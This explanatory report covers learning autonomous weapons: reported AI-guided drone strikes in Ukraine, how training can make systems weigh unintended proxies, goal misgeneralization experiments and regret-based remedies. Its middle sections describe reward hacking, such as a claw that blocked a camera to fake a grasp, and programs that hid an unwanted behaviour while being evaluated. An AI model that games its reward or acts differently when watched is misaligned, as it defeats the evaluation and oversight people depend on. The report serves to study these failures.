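# Learning autonomous weapons: values nobody specified, and how far learned decision rules can be audited

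## What does it mean for a weapon to learn its own decision rules?

An autonomous weapon system, as the United States defines it, is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also gives two other definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross refers to weapons with autonomy in their "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. The United Kingdom's definition at that time was much stricter and covered only machines able to understand higher-level intent. Under the American and Red Cross definitions, an autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. The Turkish broadcaster A News, covering the United Nations talks on these weapons, notes that some use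 no AI, and that a drone is not autonomous if a remote operator makes every targeting decision.

Engineers wrote the targeting rules of older autonomous weapons line by line. In a weapon controlled by a trained network, training determines some or all of the mapping from inputs to actions by adjusting the network's parameters. The mapping it produces is a learned decision rule. The engineers chose the training examples and the score that training was meant to improve, but they did not write the rule and may not know what it is.

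### A written rule and a trained one

The Molniya is a fixed-wing drone that Russia mass-produces. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, describes Molniyas that carry a small Nvidia computer and software trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks.

Suppose an engineer had to write the recognition rule by hand. She might have the software look for a white cylinder at least twice as long as it is wide, lying on its side near the straight edge of a pump canopy, and steer at the centre of any such shape that fills more than a thousand pixels. This may well be a bad rule, since it would miss upright fuel tanks and send the drone into a white boiler. But somebody wrote each clause into the source code for a reason, and after a mistaken strike a reader of the code can find the clause that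 caused it. Boulanin calls this handcrafted programming, in which human programmers define both the problem and the way the software solves it. The method fails where the surroundings are too varied for anyone to model in full. By Boulanin's account, the target recognition software in service in 2016 could recognise only large, well-defined objects such as tanks and radars, in good weather and against an uncluttered background.

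Now let training supply the rule. Developers start with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters. They collect training data: thousands of pictures, each with a label, "propane tank" or "no propane tank". The network turns the pixels of a picture into a score. A training program compares the score with the label and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, then does the same again for the next pictures. Write f_θ(x) for the network's output on picture x when its parameters are θ, y for the correct label, and ℓ for the penalty on a mismatch. Training looks for the θ that makes the average penalty over the N training pictures as small as possible:

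L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

L is the training objective, the score that training pushes the system to improve, either by lowering a penalty, as here, or by raising a reward. Learning from labelled examples in this way is called supervised learning. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the same newspaper investigation, gives "military truck" and "person" as categories that developers can train such a system to recognize.

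The result is a file of numbers, and no line of it describes a cylinder. In a deep network, which has many layers of steps, later layers build on earlier ones. In Boulanin's example, corners and contours combine into the outline of a person. Nobody picks these intermediate features, and the training objective L doesn't specify them either, because it depends only on outputs. Two networks that give the same scores on every training picture do equally well, even if they respond to different things in the pictures. If every tank in the collection happens to stand behind a yellow fence, a network that responds to the fence will do as well as one that responds to the tank. The fence is then a proxy, a feature that accompanies the intended goal in training but may not in use.

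Supervised learning needs a correct answer for each example, and often nobody knows one. There is no correct label, for instance, for how steeply to bank at a given moment of an approach. Reinforcement learning instead lets the system act, usually in a simulator, and gives it a reward based on the results, such as points for reaching the target and a deduction for hitting a wall. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. As Boulanin puts it, the desired behaviour is never presented to the machine. Developers of experimental air-combat agents have worked this way, choosing the reward and letting training produce the manoeuvres.

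A large pre-trained model is even less tied to a particular task. Its developers first train it on a huge general collection of text or images, typically to predict the next or missing piece, and then adapt it to a job. Militaries use such models mostly for desk work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, finds vendors advertising language models for drafting briefings and reports from intelligence data. War on the Rocks (2026) describes widespread use of general-purpose models to gather threat intelligence and inform targeting decisions. A model that advises a targeting officer is not an autonomous weapon, but it still carries whatever it learned in its general training, much of which has nothing to do with war.

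Wood and colleagues conclude from this variety that an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. A recognizer with a list of target types and an agent trained by reward can go wrong in different ways.

### Frozen systems and in situ learning

A learning weapon can be either frozen or capable of in situ learning. In a frozen system, the parameters θ no longer change after deployment, so they are the same on the last flight as on the first. With in situ learning, the system keeps learning after deployment, so one engagement can change θ and therefore the decision rule used in the next. Only this second design fits the picture that the word "learning" suggests, of a weapon that picks up habits at the front.

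The difference matters most for testing. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, points out that developers can run a static system through known scenarios and find its weaknesses before anyone fields it. If the system keeps learning, the approved version may no longer exist a month later. An enemy can also influence what the weapon learns, since camouflage, decoys and electronic warfare distort the data from which it would adapt. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition. The sheeting can cause errors in a recognizer that no longer learns but cannot change its rule, while a recognizer that learned in the field might come to treat odd sheeting as a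 sign of a propane tank.

Areej says that most AI systems are static, but this claim is about AI in general, not fielded weapons specifically. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* quotes Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, on one weapon, the Molniya. He judged it a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects, which describes a frozen system. The public accounts of drones over Ukraine contain no case of learning in flight, but that doesn't prove there is none. Wood and colleagues warn that states classify much of the design of their newest weapons, so outsiders can only make educated guesses.

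Boulanin wrote in 2016 that machine learning in weapons had not gone beyond experimental research. He thought deployment was unlikely in the near future unless engineers worked out how to verify learning systems, especially those that learn "online", meaning while in use. Recognition systems that stop learning before deployment have since been used in war, although that problem had not been solved. There is still no public evidence that weapons that keep learning in use have been deployed.

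A frozen network can still be unpredictable. It applies the same rule to every scene, including scenes unlike anything in its training data, where the rule may give answers that nobody has seen before. Boulanin's description of deep networks as a "black box" applies to frozen networks too, because one can observe their input and output but the path between them is hard to understand. Developers can also retrain the network on new footage and load the new parameters as a software update. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that military institutions grew up around hardware and never planned for a weapon that gains new abilities from an update a week after delivery. Data for retraining is already traded. In August 2026, according to War on the Rocks, the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers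 AI Labs, which gave it battlefield data for training its own military systems. A weapon updated this way changes between missions, but each version is fixed, so developers could test it before release.

### Cues, rules for acting, goals, and what "value" means here

Training can leave at least three different things in a weapon, and talk of what it has "learned" tends to run them together.

A cue is a pattern in the input that the system picks out, such as a patch of an image that it classifies as a propane tank. A rule for acting on cues determines what the system does next, such as which of two propane tanks a drone picks, or whether it dives, circles or breaks off when a bus pulls up alongside. A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour is organized to reach, so that when one route is blocked, it finds another route to the same outcome.

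Engineers can write any of these or leave it to training. Boulanin's example of a written goal is the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile. Its control system calculates the quickest and most energy-efficient approach to a target, which can require intricate steering, but its goal of attacking the predetermined target was fixed in advance. A goal produced by training may differ from the one the developers intended. In goal misgeneralization, a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

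A consideration is a feature of the situation that changes a system's choice when everything else stays fixed. Suppose a drone repeatedly chooses between two identical tanks, one of which has a person standing next to it. If the drone dives at the lone tank more often, the person's presence is a consideration for it, and the gap between the two frequencies measures how much weight that consideration carries. A value, as this report uses the word, is a consideration to which a system gives stable weight, so that the gap persists through changes of light, season and background. This definition does not require the drone to feel or understand anything. Unanticipated value learning is training that leads a system to give stable weight to a consideration its designers neither specified nor foresaw.

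The condition that "everything else stays fixed" is hard to meet. A person standing next to a tank may hide part of it, and the drone then dives less often because the recognizer has missed the tank. To an observer on the ground, the drone would seem to be sparing the person. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to hide the same part of the tank behind a crate and compare how often the drone dives. A single episode also proves little, because some control software uses randomized algorithms that can produce different behaviour from the same input, as Boulanin explains.

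This definition is broader than ordinary speech. It counts the yellow fence as a value if the drone responds to it reliably, though nobody would say that a person fooled by a fence valued fences. We use it anyway because it can be tested on a machine, and because the people near the fence are in the same danger whatever we call the drone's response. The definition also covers welcome behavior. If no engineer asked for either, a recognizer that treats a stray cue as a sign of an enemy and a controller that holds back near civilians are both examples of unanticipated value learning.

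### What is in use over Ukraine

In 2026, drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine carry software that recognizes targets. In many of the systems used so far, an operator picks the target and the software takes over the steering for the "last mile", according to Rzeczpospolita. That steering depends heavily on the trained network, but a person has chosen the target. Ukrainian investigators have now linked the same Nvidia module to four families of Russian weapons, including the V2U, an attack drone in combat use since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

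Finding an AI chip in a drone's wreckage does not establish whether the drone or a human operator chose the target. After a Russian attack on the Kyiv region on 16 March, specialists at Defense Express identified the drone that fell in central Kyiv as a Lancet with artificial intelligence on board. But the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat, quoted by Censor.NET in *Ihnat on morning drone attack on Kyiv and region*, said that the drones in that attack had communication channels through which Russian operators could control them. Two reports from the summer of 2026 describe drones that picked their own targets.

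The report that surfaced in June concerns an older event. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* at a press event that a Ukrainian unit had tested ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years before. According to Главком's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in around ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode, searching a set area and attacking whatever the recognition system found. Operators had no video and no means to intervene. Piloted drones were sent afterwards to look, and an earlier Tom's Hardware article quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

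Almost all of this rests on the word of one man, who has an interest in the technology. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that he did not oversee the test and that no footage shows the drones attacking; people inferred the cause of death from the scene. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal, and officially fields no such systems. Ukrainian policy forbids AI control of the final stage of an attack, though Kokhanovskyy says officials are discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* passes on the account of the technology site Ars Technica, which qualified the story with "if true" and noted that nobody knows how well the drones did compared with human pilots. Tom's Hardware later gave some support in its August article, which says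 that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as far back as 2024. The article's sentence also cites the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov on a separate, more recent test in Crimea, and it is unclear whether the older claim is also his.

On 6 July a Molniya drone came down near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a student of 19, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* reported in August that human operators had sent the drone towards the station and that software on board then selected the aim point, probably propane tanks. The Ukrainian side bases this on the computing module, the lack of an antenna for remote control, the absence of radio traffic from the group of about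 six aircraft, and the unencrypted contents of modules from this and other drones, which included terrain images and code showing what types of object the system was to attack. The code matters most because, as Rzeczpospolita notes, a missing antenna would not by itself prove that the drone chose its target, since it could have been flying a programmed route.

All of that evidence comes from one party to the war. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) presents the finding as settled fact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more careful. In Rzeczpospolita's version of her comments, she said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

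The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded, killing three people sheltering below. Nothing suggests that the recognizer took them for a target. They died because the drone's approach failed, on a mission whose human planners had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The strike therefore doesn't serve as an example of a learned rule that includes an unexpected consideration.

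In both reports, training seems to have supplied only the cue for an attack. People wrote the short rule for acting on that cue: attack objects of the listed types, or attack anything found in this area. No public evidence suggests that either weapon learned a goal. Neither report describes a weapon that adapts in combat, and Areej says the same of the two incidents.

### Two questions

Such weapons raise two questions. The first is what they may learn, including how training can give weight to something nobody specified, whether this has happened in real systems, and whether the result could ever be restraint as well as error. The second is what anyone can know about the learned rule after training. Testing can help answer this, as can interpretability, the set of methods for finding out what a trained network computes and why it gives an output. Both can form part of an audit, a structured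 attempt by developers or outsiders to establish what a system has learned and how it will act. Where these methods leave gaps, developers can add runtime assurance, a separate and simpler mechanism that monitors the learned controller and overrides it when it leaves set limits. States may also have to conduct a weapons review, a legal check of any new weapon before use.

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia had the drone's unencrypted computer and could read that it was to attack propane tanks. But a list of target types cannot show what the network would have accepted as a propane tank.

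## How can a trained system come to weigh something nobody specified?

Training adjusts a system only according to its score, so a feature that no engineer mentioned gains weight only if responding to it raised the score, or at least barely lowered it. This can happen in two ways. The score may reward something other than what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward misspecification. Or the score may be correct, but the training scenes fail to separate the intended goal from another goal that earns nearly the same score, which is how goal misgeneralization arises.

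If the score is wrong, the developers need to rewrite it, because more training against it only fits the system more closely to the mistake. If the score is right but the scenes are uninformative, they need different scenes, and refining the score would have little effect.

### A score that rewards the wrong thing

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what its designer actually prefers. They use "reward hacking" to mean earning a high reward by exploiting that mismatch. In one of their examples, a 2017 experiment, developers wanted a claw to grab a ball but had no formula for "grabbing", so human supervisors watched through a camera and rewarded whatever looked like a successful grasp. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like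 a grasp to the supervisors, so they rewarded it.

The supervisor could judge only the camera's picture. Some of the untrained claw's many movements happened to bring it into line with the ball, and the supervisor preferred the pictures that resulted, so training made such movements more frequent. A real grip would also have produced a good picture, but the reward did not distinguish a grip from a claw that was merely lined up with the ball in the camera's view. The claw's movements therefore came to depend on the line from the camera to the ball, although the task, as the developers understood it, had nothing to do with cameras.

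Leaving something out of the reward also gives it a weight. In an invented example, developers train an attack drone in a simulator and give it 100 points for a hit, minus one point for each second of flight. One route crosses an open field and takes 40 seconds, for 60 points. Another crosses a market and takes 35 seconds, for 65 points, so training favours the market. Neither score depends on whether the market is empty or holds three hundred people, so people in the market have a weight of exactly zero.

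Besides failing to weigh something, the drone can learn a preference nobody specified. Suppose the simulated air defences also cannot detect a drone that flies low behind rooftops. Flights over houses then survive more often and collect more points, so training gives the drone a steady preference for flying over houses. The engineers specified nothing about houses, and if nobody foresaw the preference either, this is unanticipated value learning. The reward that produced it had no bug and counted only hits and seconds, both correctly. The agent that won AlphaDogfight, a simulated air-combat contest held in 2020, is the best-known military system whose reward produced tactics that surprised pilots.

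*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon meant to reduce enemy presence, with success measured by how much gunfire its sensors pick up. It begins to attack building sites and fireworks, because silencing them also lowers the measure. No evidence supports the scenario, and it doesn't explain how the weapon comes to do this. A weapon that no longer learns after training would attack fireworks only if training had already taught it that destroying loud things is rewarded, or if it carried the measure on board and planned its actions to lower it. A recognizer with a fixed list of target types meets neither condition. The scenario illustrates the mismatch between task and measure, but nobody is known to have fielded such a weapon.

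Developers can often notice such behaviour and deduct points for it, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Ngo and colleagues accept that human feedback removes the most obvious errors in a reward, but they point out that others remain. Language models trained on human ratings, for example, frequently produce text that the learned reward scores highly and human raters score poorly. A deduction also applies only to behaviour that somebody catches, so training either reduces the behaviour or makes it harder to catch, whichever is easier. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment with "digital organisms", small programs that mutate and compete. The programs evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour while the experimenters evaluated them and to resume it afterwards. The paper by Ngo and colleagues is a position paper, mostly about systems far more capable than any drone, and much of it is conjecture.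 However, the claw and the digital organisms are observed cases, and both come from very simple systems.

### A right score and scenes that cannot tell two rules apart

The other failure needs no mistake in the score. The numbers that follow are invented.

Developers want a weapon that attacks military vehicles. They collect 1,000 training scenes and correctly label each one as "attack" if it contains a military vehicle and "hold" if it doesn't. Many military vehicles carry a radar, so the weapon's sensors also register whether anything in the scene is emitting radar. Of the 1,000 scenes, 490 contain both an emitter and a military vehicle, and 490 contain neither. Ten contain an emitter, perhaps a weather station, but no military vehicle, and ten contain a military vehicle whose radar is off.

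The rule "attack emitters" gives the right answer in 980 of 1,000 scenes. It wrongly attacks the ten lone emitters and fails to attack the ten silent vehicles. A developer who saw its 98% accuracy might well be pleased.

Now the weapon goes to a region with a busy harbour and an enemy who has learned to switch radars off. Of the next 1,000 scenes, 400 have both an emitter and a military vehicle, 300 have only an emitter, 100 have only a vehicle and 200 have neither. The same rule now errs in 400 scenes, or 40%, because an emitter predicts a vehicle less well here. In training, 98% of scenes with an emitter also had a vehicle (490 of 500). In the harbour region, 57% do (400 of 700). The weapon attacks 700 times, and in 300 of those attacks there is no military vehicle.

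Other rules fit the training scenes too:

| Rule | Errors in training | Errors in deployment | Deployment attacks with no military vehicle present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack military vehicles | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Attack emitters | 2% | 40% | 300 |
| Attack only where there is both | 1% | 10% | 0 |
| Attack where there is either | 1% | 30% | 300 |

The rules in the last two rows, "both" and "either", have identical scores in training, so the score gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In deployment, the weapon that requires both never attacks a lone civilian emitter, and its only error is missing vehicles with silent radars. The weapon that accepts either attacks every lone emitter in the harbour. Something other than the training objective therefore determines whether the developers get an over-cautious weapon or a reckless one.

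Under the rule "attack emitters", adding an emitter to a scene with no military vehicle flips the decision from "hold" to "attack". If the scene already has an emitter, adding a vehicle leaves the decision at "attack". By the earlier definition of a consideration, the emitter has all the weight in this rule and the vehicle has none, although every label in the training set was about vehicles.

Training can favour a proxy over the correct rule because real networks can't tell military vehicles from everything else without error. Suppose the best vehicle detector that this network could learn from pictures, given mud, nets and distance, errs in 3% of the training scenes. Then "attack emitters", which errs in 2%, scores better, even though the developers' score is correct. Drawing on earlier work, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*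 that any agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when it trains on a proxy. They expect learned proxies to be simpler than the intended goal, or denser, meaning that they give the learner feedback more often. They compare such agents to human beings, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who mostly care about things like food and love.

*Escape of the Gaak*, a February 2016 University of Oxford essay on the ethics of learning weapons, asks the designers of such systems which proxies will stand for "combatant". Part of the answer is that nobody has to choose them, because the system may learn to use any feature that occurred with combatants in the training data and was easier to detect than combatant status itself.

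In principle, the two failures can be told apart by scoring the system's behaviour with the training objective. The claw that blocks the camera scores well, so the objective was wrong. The weapon that strikes a weather station scores badly, because the correct label for that scene was "hold", so the objective was right and the training scenes were at fault. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction: reward hacking earns a high reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal earns a low one. Colijn and Podar illustrate goal misgeneralization with a surveillance drone that should track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys. This case is hard to classify by the test because the scenario doesn't specify whether the drone has the wrong goal, and it might equally have the right goal but misidentify the lorries.

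### What happened when the coin moved

The emitter rule is a single yes-or-no decision, so it makes little difference whether we say it learned the wrong cue or the wrong goal. The distinction matters more for an agent that moves around, avoids obstacles and takes many steps to reach something. Langosco and colleagues were the first to show such an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal, and their experiments are still the standard demonstration.

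One experiment used CoinRun, an arcade-style video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matches exactly what the developers wanted. A program generates the levels, and they differ enough that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. In the training levels, however, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that learned to go right would take the same actions and earn the same points as one that learned to get the coin.

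After training, the agent ran the levels well. The experimenters then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Its skill carried over to the new levels but no longer served the intended goal.

The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the experimenters calculated a player would if the coin were invisible, so the coin still seems to have influenced it weakly. The agent might also have been heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. To test this, the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

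The training method in the same test used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the actor went past that spot. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimates. A single training run with a correct reward had produced a different wrong goal in each component.

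Langosco and colleagues tested how much variety in training would have prevented this by training a series of agents and changing the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. With just 2% of such levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. The thousands of differences between ordinary levels had not had this effect. They taught the agent to cope with new terrain, but it never lost a point by going right. Similarly, a large and varied collection of footage is not enough by itself to prevent this problem in a weapon, because it can include every season and type of landscape and still hardly ever show an emitter without a vehicle.

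The other games show how many kinds of feature can take over:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner. In further runs they let the cheese vary within a region around the corner, and the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, over 102 trials. Nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape was the point.
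- An agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display.

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for a goal to misgeneralize in this way. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in new surroundings, since otherwise the agent just fails. There must also be a proxy that matches the intended goal during training but differs from it later. Most practical tasks meet both conditions, but this does not guarantee a wrong goal. The goal an agent learns also depends on which features its network and training method pick up most readily, and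 that is much harder to know in advance.

It may seem loose to say that a game-playing network has a "goal" at all. Langosco and colleagues offer a definition that does without anything mental. Take the path τ that the agent followed, and compare two explanations of it. On one, the path comes from an agent trying to reach some goal, with every possible goal getting a share of prior probability; write p_agt(τ) for the probability of the path on that assumption. On the other, the path comes from a device, a fixed routine that wasn't optimized for anything, with probability p_dev(τ). A goal has misgeneralized if reward in the new conditions is low and yet, on average,

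p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

One test of this definition used a small grid world with four possible moves. The calculated probability that a policy was an agent was more than 99.9% for one that reliably went to the goal's former location, and about 7% for one that had memorized a single route and moved at random once off it. In this setting, at least, the definition distinguished pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so nobody could run it on a combat drone.

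These experiments all used games with small networks and simple pictures, and the experimenters built the levels so that a proxy would be available. The results show that a system trained with a correct reward can still learn an unintended goal, but not how often this happens when nobody has deliberately provided a proxy.

### Training against the worst case

If a handful of revealing scenes can correct a learned goal, developers might search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that automates this search. The paper also proves a result about when ordinary training fails.

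They call a level distinguishing if a policy can do perfectly on the proxy goal but badly on the true one. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing, as is a scene with an emitter but no vehicle. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is small and β is large, as in the emitter example, where α is 0.02 and β is 0.4.

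Ordinary training tries to maximize the average return over the training levels, but it never quite succeeds. Let ε be the shortfall that the developers accept, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, then some policy scores within ε of the best possible training score and pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. That policy falls short on the true goal in deployment by more than β·C, where C is a threshold for how badly a proxy-following policy can do on a distinguishing level. The emitter rule fits this pattern. If a right decision scores one point and a wrong one scores none, the rule loses 0.02 on average in training, which a developer with a tolerance of 0.02 would accept, and 0.4 in deployment. The theorem establishes that such a policy exists and that the training score doesn't exclude it, but not that training will produce it.

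The alternative is to minimize regret in the worst case. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the gap between what the best policy would have earned there and what π earns:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return under the true goal. Picture an adversary who may choose any mixture of levels, and who picks the mixture on which the current policy has the most regret. Training then looks for the policy whose worst mixture is least bad. Against the emitter rule, the adversary would serve up nothing but lone emitters and silent vehicles. The rule would be wrong every time, with a regret of 1. It couldn't survive a single round of this, whereas in ordinary training it survives on the strength of the 980 scenes where it happens to be right.

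By the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on the mixture the adversary would choose. The adversary chooses the mixture with the highest regret, so regret in deployment can't be higher.

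To test this outside the theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in a corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed an α of about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, while 1% was enough in the dish maze. The 2% that had worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, since it would have been too little in two of these three worlds.

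The regret-based methods did better in most cases. They store levels on which the current policy seems to have high regret and train on them more often. In the corner maze, all of them trained the policy to pursue the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The most flexible version also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones. When the experimenters gave it the exact best score for each level, it succeeded in all three worlds at every positive value of α they tried.

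That last condition is hard to meet, because outside a toy world nobody knows the best achievable score. The practical substitute is the best score the system has ever reached on that level, which can be far too low. In keys and chests, using this substitute made the flexible method do worse than ordinary training. The adversary also failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because it seldom found one to amplify. When there were none, it could succeed only if its edits could create them.

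For weapons, the assumptions matter more than the scores. The guarantee covers only situations that the training environment can produce. If a simulator has no weather stations, the adversary cannot present one to the weapon. The method also assumes that the reward is right in those rare scenes, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge it is often least reliable. If a simulator's builders forgot civilian radars, whoever wrote the reward may well have forgotten them too. Inverse reward design, a different approach, treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

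### Does learning change only the means?

One position in the legal debate over learning weapons holds that a weapon that keeps learning in the field gets better at pursuing its goal, while the goal itself stays fixed. For example, a system built to locate and shoot targets might learn to aim a little ahead of a moving one, but it would still be locating and shooting targets. On this view, the weapon's particular behaviours may be hard to predict, but its purpose remains known.

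*Escape of the Gaak*, a University of Oxford essay first published on the Ethical War Blog of the Stockholm Centre for the Ethics of War and Peace, argues that weapons that can learn while deployed must be free to choose sub-tasks under a general order. It warns that this freedom "may inadvertently mean that one day they begin changing the very goals themselves". The essay is named after a small robot that escaped from an experiment at a science centre in South Yorkshire in 2002. Left alone for fifteen minutes, Gaak found a gap in a barrier, crossed a car park and nearly collided with a car by the M1 motorway.

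Gaak doesn't support the claim. A robot built to hunt other robots could have gone through a gap in front of it and ended up in the car park without changing its goal, or without having anything worth calling a goal. The essay also doesn't explain how choosing sub-tasks would lead to choosing goals. A chess program picks new sub-tasks at every move, but its goal remains checkmate.

But the reassuring position has a worse problem, which arises before the weapon has learned anything in the field. "The goal" can mean what the developers wanted, the score they wrote down, or the outcome that the trained system's behaviour is organized to reach. The position is right that the score stays fixed, because changing a network's parameters doesn't rewrite the reward function, which is separate code. But it also assumes that the system pursues what the score describes. The CoinRun agent was rewarded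 for coins throughout training, yet it learned to run to the right. It was frozen when the experimenters tested it, so its goal hadn't drifted. The wrong goal was already in place when training ended, and a reviewer would have had no reason to be reassured that it would never change.

If a system has the wrong goal, getting better at pursuing it makes things worse. Ngo and colleagues explain this with an agent that has two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. If the ratings are biased, an agent with better predictions more reliably reaches results it should have avoided. In the harbour example, the weapon attacks 300 lone emitters. It destroys 150 of them if it hits half of what it aims at, but 270 once it has learned to lead its targets and allow for wind well enough to hit nine times in ten. Each of these improvements is purely in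 means, which the reassuring position regards as harmless.

Learning in the field can also shift the effective goal towards or away from the intended rule while the score stays constant. Suppose someone tells the harbour weapon after each attack whether there was really a military vehicle. With 300 lone emitters in every 1,000 scenes, the evidence against "attack emitters" is overwhelming, and further training would probably push the weapon towards the intended rule. Suppose instead that the weapon scores itself and counts an attack as a success when the radar signal stops. A destroyed weather station stops transmitting, so every mistaken strike counts as a success and strengthens the rule that caused it. Nobody has publicly run this experiment on a weapon, but the result follows from how training works. In war, it is much easier to find out whether a signal has stopped than whether the target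 was a military vehicle.

The essay is right that goals can change, but for a different reason from the one it gives. The closest example in the experiments is the agent that collected keys. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent came to collect them for their own sake, so a sub-goal became a goal. This happened during training, under a correct and unchanging reward, and not because anyone had let the agent revise its orders.

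The reassuring position is partly right, because engineers can specify the goal by hand and use training only for the means of reaching it. If the Meteor missile had a learned steering system, training that system would not change the target designated beforehand. This holds only if the target is specified without relying on a trained network. If a trained recognizer decides what counts as a target, the weapon can follow the written order "attack military vehicles" only as well as the recognizer's learned cue identifies them.

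A system can have the right goal and still learn a means of reaching it that introduces a consideration that matters. The imaginary drone that tended to fly over houses had the right target. The lawyers who defend the position allow for this by calling for a new legal review when learning raises the risk to civilians, even if the goal is unchanged.

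## What have systems trained for military tasks learned that surprised their makers?

People often cite four stories as evidence that a trained weapon will surprise its makers. The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a simulated air combat contest, took place before a public audience, and the organisers and several contestants have published accounts of it. The drone that "killed" its operator, which made headlines in 2023, existed only in a thought experiment. The story of a neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks is almost certainly a legend. The robot Gaak escaped from its pen in 2002, according to press reports, but it was a science centre exhibit and nobody had trained it for a military task.

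### How Heron Systems trained its dogfighter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to know whether a learning program could master the dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. It chose eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, a university institute and several small firms. Their agents flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one fights. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest, which four of its staff describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022).

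Aviation Week's *DARPA* has the most detail on the winner, Falco, the agent of a small company, Heron Systems. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly. Heron trained Falco by reinforcement learning for a total of about five weeks, over billions of simulated fights against a league of 102 other agents. These agents differed in their rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. An agent that practises against one opponent can learn tricks that beat only that opponent, and Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited the league with making Falco robust.

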